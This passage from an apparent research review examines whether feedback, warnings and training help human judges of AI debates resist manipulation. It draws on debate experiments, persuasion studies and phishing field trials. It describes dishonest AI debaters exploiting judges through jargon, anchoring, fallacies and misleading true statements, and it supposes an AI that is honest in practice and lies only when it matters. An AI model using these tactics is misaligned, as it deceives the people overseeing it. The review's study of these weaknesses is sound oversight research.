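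This is evidence against asking people to label techniques, which is only one form of explanation. A reader who knows that a tweet is a "conspiracy theory" still has to find out what is wrong with its claim. The Harmony Square exercise came closer to a real explanation. Players saw a headline about a microchip company opening an office near a drug company, then read that the headline implied a connection that did not exist. But Leder and colleagues did not compare this feedback with right-or-wrong feedback in a randomised experiment.

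Research on lie detection offers weak evidence that feedback works better when combined with instruction about a speaker's behaviour. Three studies of this combination in Hauch and colleagues' meta-analysis found effects of 0.49, 0.54 and 1.50, all larger than the average for feedback alone, but the studies differed too much for Hauch and colleagues to average them. A trial could randomly assign half of a group of debate judges to receive only the verdict and half to also be shown the specific step that misled them, then test both halves on other kinds of misleading steps.

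### Calibration in forecasting tournaments

Forecasters get unusually clear feedback because the events they predict either happen or do not. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) tested ways of improving predictions of world events in the tournament that Irving and Askell found encouraging. The probability training taught people to counter common biases, start from how often similar events had happened, and average several estimates where they had them. Some forecasters also worked in teams, and the researchers put the top 2% together in elite teams. Training, teamwork and this selection all improved accuracy, including calibration, the match between how sure people are and how often they are right.

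*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Tetlock and colleagues, 2015) analysed more than 150,000 forecasts that 743 people made about 199 events over two years. Some people were consistently better than others, and those who had probability training or worked in a team tended to be more accurate. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) covers four years of forecasting tournaments and a training course that combined lessons on biases with political knowledge. All the forecasters could see how events turned out, whether or not they had taken the course, so comparing the two groups measures the value of the course more than the value of feedback.

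The usual way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The same score can be applied to a debate judge. If she is 90% sure of every verdict but right in only 70% of debates, her average score is

0.7 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.25

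This is no better than saying 50% every time. If feedback teaches her to say 70%, her score improves to 0.21, but her verdicts stay the same and she still gets three in ten wrong.

Better calibration could still be useful, because developers could send a judge's least certain verdicts to another judge. But calibration is an average over the cases she has seen. Suppose she is 90% sure in each of 100 practice debates and right in 90 of them, and the same ambiguous phrase misled her in the other ten. If a debater uses that phrase in every debate, the judge will still feel 90% sure but will always be wrong, and developers won't send those verdicts to a second judge.

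### The JudgeGPT study of AI-generated text

Loth, Kappes and Pahl (2026), in *Eroding the Truth-Default*, report that people improved with exposure to AI-generated text. On their website, JudgeGPT, 154 people made 918 judgements of short news texts, about six each. Participants used sliders to rate how likely a text was to be fake and how likely it was to have been written by a machine.

Early in a session, participants began giving texts lower machine scores, meaning they thought a human was more likely to have written them. Loth and colleagues interpret this as learning to detect AI text, but it could be a change in response bias. Lower scores are more accurate for human texts but less accurate for AI texts. Overall, the scores for human and AI texts did not differ significantly, so the participants as a group could not tell them apart.

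Loth and colleagues also describe the site as giving immediate feedback, but their account of the procedure includes none. The study had no comparison group that judged texts under other conditions. People who said they were familiar with fake news were somewhat better at identifying who had written a text (a correlation of 0.35), but the researchers had not taught them about it. The study is therefore not good evidence for feedback training.

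Loth and colleagues mention a larger analysis in which they found that people became worse at spotting fake news as a session went on, a decline they attribute to fatigue. If debate judges tire in the same way, then late in a long practice session they could be learning from cases they have not read carefully.

### Results for the most deceptive items

None of these studies separately reports how training changed accuracy on the most deceptive items. Hauch and colleagues separate results for lies from results for truths, but a liar who fools nine people in ten counts in the same average as one who fools nobody. In forecasting, an average Brier score likewise combines easy and misleading questions. Leder and colleagues come closest because they publish results for individual headlines in a supplement, but their main discussion of those headlines is about which true ones lost players' trust.

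Identifying the hardest headlines afterwards would not quite solve the problem, because a headline that fooled unusually many people did so partly by chance and will tend to fool fewer in the next test, even without training. Researchers could avoid this by using one group of untrained people to find the five most deceptive of 40 headlines, then comparing new trained and untrained groups on those five.

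Researchers would have to repeat the search with trained judges too, because training can change which debates are hardest. In the quotation example, a debate with a precise but selective quotation became one of the hardest for the judge only after she learned from feedback to trust precision.

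## Experiments with judges of AI debates

In recent experiments, people have judged debates between AI systems, or between human debaters standing in for them. Two research teams gave their judges practice with feedback but had no untrained group for comparison. None of the five studies below randomly assigned debate judges to training, so they cannot show how much it helps. They do show which mistakes judges make, including some that practice did not remove.

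### Practised judges at New York University

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, give the fullest account of experienced judges. They recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges: 12 undergraduates from the university's debate team, six members of the research team, and a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years. The debates were about science fiction stories that only the debaters could read. One debater defended the right answer to a hard comprehension question and the other a wrong one. The judge had to rely on the debaters' claims and short quotations from the story, which the software marked as genuine.

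After each round, the judge could question the debaters, gave each answer a probability, and either ended the debate or asked for another round. The judge's final score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability given to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who is 99% sure loses almost nothing if right but more than six points if wrong, so the best strategy is to report one's real degree of belief. The researchers paid everyone by the hour whatever their score, but ranked them on a leaderboard.

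Michael and colleagues wanted to see how debate works when everyone performs as well as possible, so they gave participants feedback. Judges learned the correct answer as soon as a debate ended, and wrote down why they thought they had been right or wrong. The group also met regularly to go over debates that had gone badly.

The judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates between people and in 74% of the 96 consultancies. Some questions were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer, so even a perfect judge would probably have scored only about 92.5%. When OpenAI's GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, which is no real difference. Human consultants arguing for the wrong answer misled judges 40% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 13% of the time.

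Michael and colleagues do not report whether accuracy or calibration improved as the judges gained experience. The two best judges got all 36 of their debates right, but most participants had competed in debates before, so their accuracy may reflect earlier skill. Practice during the experiment probably doesn't explain why judges did better in debates than in consultancies, because the consultancies started about four months later, when many judges had more experience.

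The group's notes from the feedback sessions show some of what the judges learned. One tip was to ask for the text around a quotation, which would have exposed the selective quotation from the ship's log in the earlier example. Other tips relied on GPT-4's particular weaknesses. For instance, judges found that it often gave away the right answer when they asked it to summarise the story, and that few quotations were a sign of dishonesty, but neither tip would work against a debater that lied more skilfully.

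The debaters also learned from these sessions. Dishonest consultants learned to seem cooperative when a judge grew suspicious, while judges heard that they should not trust people just for engaging with them. Of the five studies, only this one let the persuaders learn from earlier verdicts and change their approach. But there were few persuaders, and they had only a few months. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies.

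### The mistakes that remained

The judges got about two dozen of the human debates wrong. Michael and colleagues looked for the causes of each mistake, and often found more than one. These were among them:

| Cause | Share of wrong verdicts |
|---|---|
| The honest debater left out important evidence | 46% |
| The judge missed a clear argument by the honest debater | 38% |
| The dishonest debater played to a false intuition of the judge's | 29% |
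| The judge ended the debate after one round | 25% |
| The judge misread the question | 17% |
| Rhetoric and style persuaded the judge | 8% |

Rhetoric accounts for only about two of these verdicts, so a course on manipulative style would have helped these judges less than reading closely and taking their time. Rhetoric might matter more in debates about other subjects, since these judges could always ask for another line of the story.

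One debate shows how much an extra round can matter. The question was why a Russian spy had sold weapons to two Cubans. The honest debater argued that the spy wanted scapegoats for his own plan, and the dishonest debater argued that the spy wanted the Cubans to make trouble for the Americans. After one round, the judge was 70% confident in the wrong answer and complained that the honest debater had not mentioned the weapons. The honest debater pointed out that he had quoted a line about them, and the judge apologised and moved to 60% confidence in the right answer. The honest debater then quoted a passage in which the spy plants the Cubans' invoice in a stolen car, and the judge finished at 99%. When a consultant argued unopposed for the wrong answer to the same question, the judge chose that answer.

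In a third of the mistakes, the judge ended the debate after a single round or immediately after changing sides. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round in both situations. This rule would work even if the judge had forgotten all their training, and a debater could not persuade the judge to skip the extra round.

Feedback did not eliminate overconfidence either. When judges were at least 95% sure, they were right in only 88% of debates. If developers had accepted these verdicts without a second opinion, about one in eight would have been wrong. Judges were overconfident even though the scoring rule penalizes it and the screen displayed the score they would get for each possible outcome. Before the deduction for extra rounds, a judge who is right 88% of the time loses an average of 0.81 points per debate by always saying 99%, but 0.53 by always saying 88%.

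### Manipulation in detective debates

To test manipulation directly, Liu and colleagues had AI models write 68 debates about four detective stories, in which one debater accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. Each story had one plain debate and 16 versions in which one debater used a manipulative style. The styles were long-windedness, professional-sounding jargon, fallacies such as straw men and false dilemmas, and anchoring, which exploits people's tendency to stick to the first information they hear. Each of 369 people read one debate and chose a side. A correct choice earned them 50 cents on top of their $4.50 fee.

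The shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the manipulator is an average from a neutral starting point, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.9 to 14.2. Moving the manipulation from one debater to the other would therefore change the first debater's chance of winning by about 17 points. The estimates for the separate styles ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for long-windedness, but none was statistically significant on its own, so a trainer could not use them to decide which style to teach first.

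All the judges had practiced on one case beforehand and received immediate feedback. This evidently did not make them immune to manipulation. It may have helped a little, but there is no way to know because no group skipped the practice.

The opposing debater never responded to the manipulation, because Liu and colleagues wrote the plain debate first and then rewrote only the manipulator's arguments and rebuttals. If one debater set up a false dilemma, the other could not point out a third option. An honest debater who could reply might well have reduced the shift.

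On the other hand, the manipulations were probably far from the most effective possible. Liu and colleagues tried each manipulated debate on six AI judges. They kept it if at least one judge switched to the manipulator's side and none switched away, and otherwise generated a new version. This was a small search for arguments that work on AI models, and the debates did not change once people started judging them. A debater trained on human verdicts might have found stronger manipulations. The 8.6 points are therefore an average over one fixed set of attacks, and the worst case could be much higher.

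Speaking order seemed to matter even more. People were right 63% of the time when the correct debater spoke first and 41% when the correct debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the first speaker. But there were only four stories, and each kept the same speaking order in every version. The correct debater spoke first in two of them, and those two may have been easier to solve.

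### Would it help to notice the manipulation?

After giving their verdicts, participants said whether they had noticed any bias and on which side. The 88 people who correctly named the manipulated side had chosen it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. This difference may mean that teaching judges to detect manipulation would help, but there are other explanations.

Because the question came after the verdict, people may have found fault with whichever side they had just rejected. In a hypothetical group of 300 judges, 175 vote for the manipulated side and 125 against it, and noticing the manipulation influences none of their votes. If people accuse a side more readily after voting against it, 42 of the 175 (24%) might name the manipulated side, compared with 46 of the 125 (37%).

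| | Named the manipulated side | Did not name it |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for the manipulated side | 42 | 133 |
| Voted against it | 46 | 79 |
| Share who voted for it | 48% | 63% |

These invented judges produce the same two percentages as the real ones, although detecting manipulation did not help them. Careful reading could have a similar effect, since careful readers may be better at both noticing jargon and following the evidence. Clumsy writing could too, if it made some of the manipulated speeches both easy to spot and unconvincing.

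Even if noticing manipulation makes judges vote against the manipulator, their verdicts may be no more accurate, because the manipulator was right in half of the manipulated debates. To learn whether detection helps, researchers could teach a random half of the judges to detect manipulation and compare their accuracy with the other half's.

Liu and colleagues also found that people who cited physical evidence to explain their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for others who gave an explanation. They suggest directing judges' attention to such evidence, but acknowledge that the finding is only a correlation. As with precise quotations, a dishonest debater could exploit this attention, perhaps by building its case around a muddy boot unrelated to the crime.

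### Judges with opinions of their own

The judges at New York University knew nothing about the stories beforehand, but on many important questions people already have an opinion, which a debater may be able to use. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, studied this using factual claims about COVID-19. From 650 candidates they selected 34 people with mainstream views about the disease and 34 sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of the AI model GPT-4o argued for and against a claim for three rounds. In the others, a single copy argued for one side as a consultant. The judges could ask questions, and gave a verdict before and after each session. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

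| Judges | Accuracy in debates, before and after | Accuracy in consultancies, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |

Both groups gained about seven points from debates. The consultant did the most harm when it argued against judges who had started with the right answer. Only 49% of their final verdicts were right. Having an opponent limited such harm, providing some of the protection that one might otherwise seek from training. Mainstream judges gave up a correct answer in 8.6% of debates, compared with 22.9% of consultancies.

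However, these debaters seldom tried to manipulate anyone. When Rahman and colleagues had two AI models classify the tactics, they found mostly conflicting evidence and appeals to critical thinking, and hardly any flattery or stories. The experiment is good evidence that people with strong opinions can learn from a debate, but it provides little evidence of how they would cope with a debater who exploited those opinions.

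A second experiment comes slightly closer to that. Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the backgrounds and beliefs of the human participants. Debaters who knew these details could tailor their arguments, yet the judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% when the debaters did not know them. But both debaters had the same information, and neither had been trained to exploit it.

Carro and colleagues also chose judges who were often wrong at the start. Their participants picked one of two statements about a little-known technology, such as the safety of "mirror life". The researchers balanced the groups so that about half the participants began with a false belief about the technology in general. After participants read a debate in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A consultant made no significant difference, with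 accuracy at 51.3% before and 48.8% after.

Judges could have achieved part of that gain by tossing a coin, which would have raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 50%, so debate took them less than eight points beyond guessing. The gain is also an average-case result, as Carro and colleagues acknowledge.

### Checking an answer that is usually right

In all these experiments, the judge knew that each side was equally likely to be right, or had no reason to think otherwise. People who supervise a good AI system will more often expect it to be right. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) asked 106 freelancers to check GPT-4's answers to 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The participants knew that the answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time" (75% were). They spent about 20 minutes per question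 researching online. A random half of the participants also received six questions from GPT-4 about each answer, meant to help them find mistakes.

This guidance is a tool rather than training, but it is the only method of improving people's checking that the five studies tested in a randomised comparison. Participants with guidance were right 73% of the time and those without it 74%, so it did not help. Both groups were right slightly less often than if they had accepted all of GPT-4's answers.

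Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Many participants looked for something that contradicted the answer, did not find it, and took this as confirmation. Guided participants gained as much confidence in wrong answers as unguided ones did, but less in right answers. The guidance therefore made people more doubtful only of correct answers, which resembles the general distrust that critics of inoculation games reported. The guidance was also mediocre. Experts thought that only 39% of the suggested questions would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

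Recchia and colleagues had earlier tried a simple form of debate with 192 people, who could chat with a weaker model, GPT-3.5, before answering. Half also read one argument for each possible answer, with no replies. People who only chatted were right 69% of the time, and those who also read the arguments were right 73% of the time. Neither group did better than the model alone, which scored 75%.

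These results suggest a danger in feedback training, because a judge who practised on these 48 questions with feedback might well learn to accept the AI's answer every time. Her accuracy would rise to 75%, but she would be wrong on all 12 questions where GPT-4 was wrong. She would also believe an AI system that was honest during practice and lied only when it mattered. Practice sets should probably contain a much higher share of wrong answers than judges will meet at work, though judges trained on them may reject too many correct answers.

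### Juries instead of better judges

Developers could also leave judges as they are and have several vote. Carro and colleagues tested this by combining individual verdicts from two of their experiments into group decisions. The table shows the accuracy of these groups and of people who discussed the debate with each other or with two AI models.

| Method | Before the debate | After the debate | After discussion |
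|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |
| Discussion among people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

Accuracy improved most when judges voted, but most of that improvement came from the debate. After the debate, individuals in the same two experiments were right about 61% of the time. A simple majority vote added only one or two percentage points, and weighting votes by confidence added about four. If three judges are each right 61% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote should be right about 66% of the time. The simple vote fell short of that, perhaps by chance or because people tended to make the same mistakes.

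Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy in these experiments. Among people who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 after the debate, 74% were right. But weighting votes by confidence also gives a manipulative debater a reason to make jurors certain of the wrong answer, because one such juror can outweigh two hesitant jurors who are right.

Discussion did not significantly help people, and it sometimes made AI judges worse. When three copies of the same model had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. In panels of identical models that did not have to agree, the only judge with the right answer gave it up more often (25.8%) than the only judge with the wrong answer corrected it (17.7%). Discussion did raise the accuracy of mixed panels of seven, from 58.3% to 64.3%. The judges on these panels differed both in their models and in the personas the researchers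 had assigned them, so it is unclear which kind of variety helped.

None of these experiments tested a deliberate attack on a jury, but a hypothetical example shows when a jury might resist one. A debater has a technique that fools one of three jurors 90% of the time, and the jurors err independently. If the technique fools each of the other two only 20% of the time, the debater wins the majority in 32.8% of debates. If it fools each of the three 90% of the time, the debater wins 97.2% of debates, and the jury does worse than a single juror would, as happened with the seven biased people in the earlier example.

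If all the jurors take the same training course, they may be left with the same weaknesses, and a debater that finds one can win the whole vote. Giving them different courses might make their weaknesses differ, and would take few extra resources. However, a debater with room for several manipulative techniques in one speech could still aim a different one at each juror.

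## Warnings and training tested against live AI persuaders

Liu and colleagues' participants read finished debates, so the debaters could not respond to their doubts. In most of the experiments below, people talked with an AI system that could answer their objections. This is a harder test than using a fixed set of attacks, but easier than using an adaptive attacker, because nobody retrained the AI to get around the defence. Participants heard only one side, as in a consultancy.

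### How persuasive AI systems are

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, moved people 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did. The AI systems moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

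The researchers then gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view, and what the AI would have written in their place. The debaters improved by one point, which could easily be due to chance.

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and its checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. The share of false claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied.

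Most of the effect had faded when the researchers contacted people again, typically ten months later. This fading would not protect a debate judge, who gives a verdict straight away.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether the truth gives a persuader an advantage. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had an AI argue for or against it. In the first experiment, which used a version of GPT-4o stripped of its safeguards, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The sizes of these two effects did not differ significantly. Ordinary GPT-4o had similar effects, and three of four newer models raised belief by 16 to 23 points. The fourth, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when instructed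 to argue for it.

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments cut the rise in belief to 4.6 points and left the fall at 11.0. The rise shrank partly because the model then failed to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations. But belief also rose in the conversations with the most accurate claims. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or misleading people with true statements. A judge who checked each statement separately would miss it, as the reader did in the example of the bridge.

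### Older research on forewarning

A forewarning tells people that someone is about to try to persuade them but, unlike inoculation, does not include a sample argument and its refutation. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, pooled experiments on such warnings and found that their effect depends on when researchers measure it.

In 17 studies that measured attitudes after the message, warned people were 0.38 standard deviations less persuaded than unwarned people. In 20 studies that measured attitudes after the warning but before the message, warned people had moved towards the message by 0.37 standard deviations. Wood and Quinn think people agree in advance so that they won't feel gullible later. The shift was large when people expected an expert (0.71) and absent when they expected a peer (−0.04), and it disappeared if the experimenter cancelled the message. A judge who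 hears that a brilliant AI system is about to speak might move towards its position at first, though probably not for long.

Warnings did not clearly make people better at telling good arguments from bad ones. If they had, warned people should have resisted weak arguments more than strong ones, but Wood and Quinn found no significant effect of argument strength. With so few studies, they could have missed an effect. They also left out messages that argued both sides, so their results don't apply directly to debate.

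### A short warning about AI

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of a few sentences in an experiment with 3,208 Americans. One group read that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that someone can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. A control group read no warning. Everyone then had a conversation of at least three exchanges with an AI that tried to change their mind.

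In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people talked with Grok 4.5 about one of 15 political questions, such as whether to raise the federal minimum wage. The AI argued against each person's initial view, or for a randomly chosen side if that view was near the middle of the scale. Some people in the second experiment also learned which answer the AI would argue for.

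| Experiment | Warning | Reduction in persuasion, in points out of 100 (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Housing | General | 1.81 (0.74 to 2.89) |
| 15 political questions | General | 3.23 (−0.04 to 6.51) |
| 15 political questions | General, plus the AI's side | 3.50 (0.06 to 6.93) |

Naming the AI's side had no detectable additional effect. Combining the experiments, Orchinik and Rand estimate that people without a warning moved 8.4 points towards the AI's position (0.5 to 16.3), and that warnings reduced this shift by 48.1% (36.8 to 59.5).

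That percentage makes the effect sound larger than it is in points. The pooled reduction was 2.06 points, about a quarter of 8.4, not half. The two figures differ because attitudes changed much more on some topics than on others, and averaging percentages weights the topics differently from averaging points. However, people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time, even if nobody has argued with them. If this explains some of the 8.4 points, the warning removed a larger share of the real persuasion than the percentage suggests.

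This is still the most encouraging result so far for brief training against a live persuader. The warning takes under a minute to read, and people were free to raise doubts that the AI could answer. But the paper has not been peer-reviewed, and Orchinik and Rand measured attitudes only right after the conversation. They found no significant variation between topics, but the second experiment had only about 27 people per topic in each group. That is too few to reveal a topic on which the warning failed, so the result holds only on average. A persuader trained against warned people might also learn to get around the warning, for instance by first conceding a point to seem balanced.

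### Resisting persuasion and judging correctly

Orchinik and Rand could measure only how far people's views moved, not whether warned people were right more often, because most of their topics have no agreed correct answer. They found no significant drop in general trust in AI, which they take as a sign that the warning acted specifically on persuasion. But someone can trust AI as much as before and still dismiss an accurate argument. Orchinik and Rand leave open whether warnings block accurate persuasion too.

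A simple calculation shows why this matters for judges. Suppose a judge's first opinion is right with probability p, the AI always argues against that opinion, and the judge switches with probability s. The judge ends up right either by starting right and staying, or by starting wrong and switching:

p(1 − s) + (1 − p)s = p + s(1 − 2p)

This assumes that the AI is equally persuasive when right and when wrong, which is roughly what Costello and colleagues found, on average, when it was free to lie. If a warning halves the switching rate from 40% to 20%, the judge's accuracy changes as follows:

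| First opinion is right | Final accuracy without warning | Final accuracy with warning |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 54% | 62% |
| 50% of the time | 50% | 50% |
| 30% of the time | 46% | 38% |

The warning keeps judges closer to their initial opinions, which helps only if those opinions are usually right. A trial could measure the warning's effect on accuracy by using factual questions and having the AI argue for the correct answer in half of the conversations.

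### Playing the part of a language model

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried a longer lesson of about 15 minutes, in which people play the role of a language model in training. They predict the next word of a text, imitate model answers to questions, and choose which of two responses would earn a higher reward. They also see examples of manipulation and produce persuasive messages about losing weight. A control group watched a video on the history of AI.

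The 274 participants then met one of three persuaders based on GPT-4o. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, one asked for money without naming a cause, and one recommended hotels while promoting "featured" ones. The lesson lowered the odds of persuasion by 42% (odds ratio 0.58, p = 0.045). The corresponding drop in probability is smaller. In the control group, 32.4% of people agreed to pay the persuader that named no cause, and an odds ratio of 0.58 would bring that down to about 22%.

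The result is only just significant, and participants knew they would not lose real money. The success rate fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may make people resist legitimate persuasion as well as manipulation. They see hints of discernment in the amounts promised. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had taken the lesson promised more to the charity than the control group did ($72 against $63) and less to the persuader with no cause ($43 against $61). But the lesson also affected who agreed to pay, so these groups may differ in other ways.

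The lesson raised people's scores on an AI literacy questionnaire, but those scores did not predict who resisted persuasion, so such a questionnaire would be a poor test of training.

Fan and colleagues also compared their results with an OpenAI test in which another AI model played the target. GPT-4o obtained money from that model in up to 57% of conversations, far above the 32.4% among people. Experimenters who use AI models in place of human judges may therefore misjudge how easily people are persuaded.

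### Labels

Labelling a text as AI-written seems to do less than warning readers about motives. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a GPT-4o message in favour of a policy, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told some readers that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author. The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it, but support in that group rose about as much as it did among readers who saw no label (a difference of 0.1 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 2.0).

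Earlier findings were mixed. The survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024) describes one experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they believed an AI had written them, and another in which disclosure made little difference to messages tailored to the reader's personality.

Orchinik and Rand's warning may have worked better than a label because it gave people a reason to expect one-sided evidence. But Gallegos and colleagues used fixed messages on less divisive subjects, so the two results are not directly comparable. A label would be pointless in debate because the judge already knows that both sides are AI systems.

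### When an opponent can give the warning

A debate judge already knows that each side is trying to win, which covers most of Orchinik and Rand's warning. The debate format may therefore already produce part of the 48% reduction, and repeating the warning before a debate might add little.

The opponent can give the judge a more useful warning, about a particular claim just after the judge has heard it. The closest evidence comes from Costello and colleagues' experiments. After an AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, the researchers told participants that it had misled them, and an AI then rebutted the false claims one by one in a second conversation. In the first experiment, belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. In the fourth experiment, the researchers also corrected false claims that the AI had made while arguing *against*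 a theory. People kept their more accurate beliefs, so the corrections did not simply reverse the AI's effect.

The corrections had the researchers' authority behind them, and the first AI could not answer them. An honest debater would have a harder job, because the correction would come from a rival and the dishonest side could dispute it. Correcting false claims may also help less against paltering, which misleads with true statements, because the honest debater has to explain what those statements leave out.

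The number of claims is another problem. If a dishonest debater makes 37 claims in a conversation, an honest opponent with the same space cannot answer them all thoroughly. In the debates at New York University, mistakes most often happened because the honest debater left out important evidence. A word limit for both sides would reduce the number of claims without requiring any training for the judge. But it would probably make accurate arguments less persuasive too, since true and false claims were about equally persuasive in Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations.

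When there is no opponent to warn the judge, software might do so. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents an interface for exposing manipulative tactics in language models, and *AI Watchdog* (2026) presents interfaces for detecting manipulation in conversations with AI. Both papers cite research on how people tune out security warnings they see too often. A judge could likewise tune out an opponent who objects to every sentence, so an honest debater would do better to save accusations of manipulation for the claim that decides the case.

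## Field studies of trained staff and changing phishing attacks

In phishing, criminals send deceptive messages, usually emails that seem to come from a colleague or a familiar company, to get people to click a harmful link or give away a password. They keep changing these messages, and many employers train their staff to recognise them. Studies that tracked tens of thousands of these employees at work provide the largest body of field evidence on people trained against deceivers who change their approach, and the results are mostly discouraging.

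### How the training works

In a simulated campaign, an employer sends its staff a harmless imitation of a phishing email, known as a lure. It might announce a new dress code and ask people to click a link for details. Anyone who clicks has failed the test and lands on a web page that explains the trick and points out the warning signs. Security specialists call this embedded training because people get the lesson as soon as they make the mistake.

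Embedded training is an incomplete form of feedback training. People who ignore the lure learn nothing from it, and nobody finds out when they have wrongly distrusted a genuine email.

To find out whether the training works, an employer has to compare trained and untrained staff on the same lures, because a falling failure rate may only mean that the later lures were easier to spot.

### The hospital experiment

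Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, analysed such a comparison at UC San Diego Health, a large Californian hospital system. The hospital randomly assigned 19,789 employees to five groups and sent each employee one lure a month for eight months in 2023. After failing a test, employees in two groups saw a page of tips, and those in two others worked through interactive questions. In each pair, one group got general advice and the other got advice about the lure they had just fallen for. The control group saw only an error message. Employees within each group received the lures in different orders, so that a month with an easy lure would not distort the comparison.

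Trained staff failed less often, but by an average of only 1.7 percentage points. The table shows five of the ten lures, with the four trained groups averaged together.

| Lure | Untrained staff who clicked | Trained staff who clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Problem with a login account | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Building evacuation plan | 11.7% | 8.6% |
| Traffic ticket | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Dress code | 30.0% | 27.1% |
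| Vacation policy | 31.0% | 30.8% |
| **Average of all ten lures** | **13.8%** | **12.0%** |

Training cut clicks on the login lure by about two-thirds, but few people fell for that lure even without training. Although average error fell slightly, training made almost no difference to clicks on the vacation lure, the most effective of the ten, and one trained group clicked on it more often than the control group did. Training did help against another strong lure, the dress code lure, on which trained staff did about three points better.

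The choice of lure affected failure rates far more than the training did. Across all staff, the rates ranged from 1.8% for a message about an Outlook password to 30.8% for one about the vacation policy.

The hospital also required everyone to take an online security course once a year. Ho and colleagues found no significant relationship between how recently people had taken it and how often they failed.

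### When one click is enough

A criminal who needs only one password to get into a network can email many people and use the best lure available. Suppose an attacker emails ten employees who decide independently, and either sends each person one of the hospital's ten lures at random or sends everyone the vacation lure.

| Chance of at least one click | Untrained staff | Trained staff |
|---|---|---|
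| One person, random lure | 14% | 12% |
| Ten people, random lures | 77% | 72% |
| One person, vacation lure | 31% | 31% |
| Ten people, vacation lure | 98% | 97% |

Training lowers the attacker's chance of success from 77% to 72% when the lures are random. The attacker can raise it to 97% by switching to the vacation lure. To do this, the attacker only has to notice which of ten emails got the most clicks.

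An attacker can also keep trying the same people. In the first month, 9.7% of the hospital's staff failed. By the eighth month, 56% had failed at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven lures. If everyone had been equally likely to fall for each lure, about two-thirds would have failed at least once. Some people were therefore more vulnerable than others, but the hospital could not have solved the problem by finding a small group of careless employees.

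Persistence would help a debater in training too. If a judge resists its first seven manipulative arguments but accepts the eighth, the debater may learn to rely on the eighth.

### Results from other employers

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021) reports the largest controlled trial before the hospital experiment. The researchers worked with a company that sent eight lures to 14,733 employees over 15 months. A random half saw a training page if they did something dangerous, such as entering a password. The trained half clicked 3,593 times and the untrained half 3,087 times, so training seems to have made people more vulnerable. Overall, 32.1% of the employees clicked at least once, and 25.4% did something dangerous.

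One possible reason is that the page reassured people. In a later survey, 43% of those who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, and 40% chose the answer that the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought the company had just stopped a real attack. Only 151 people completed the survey, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

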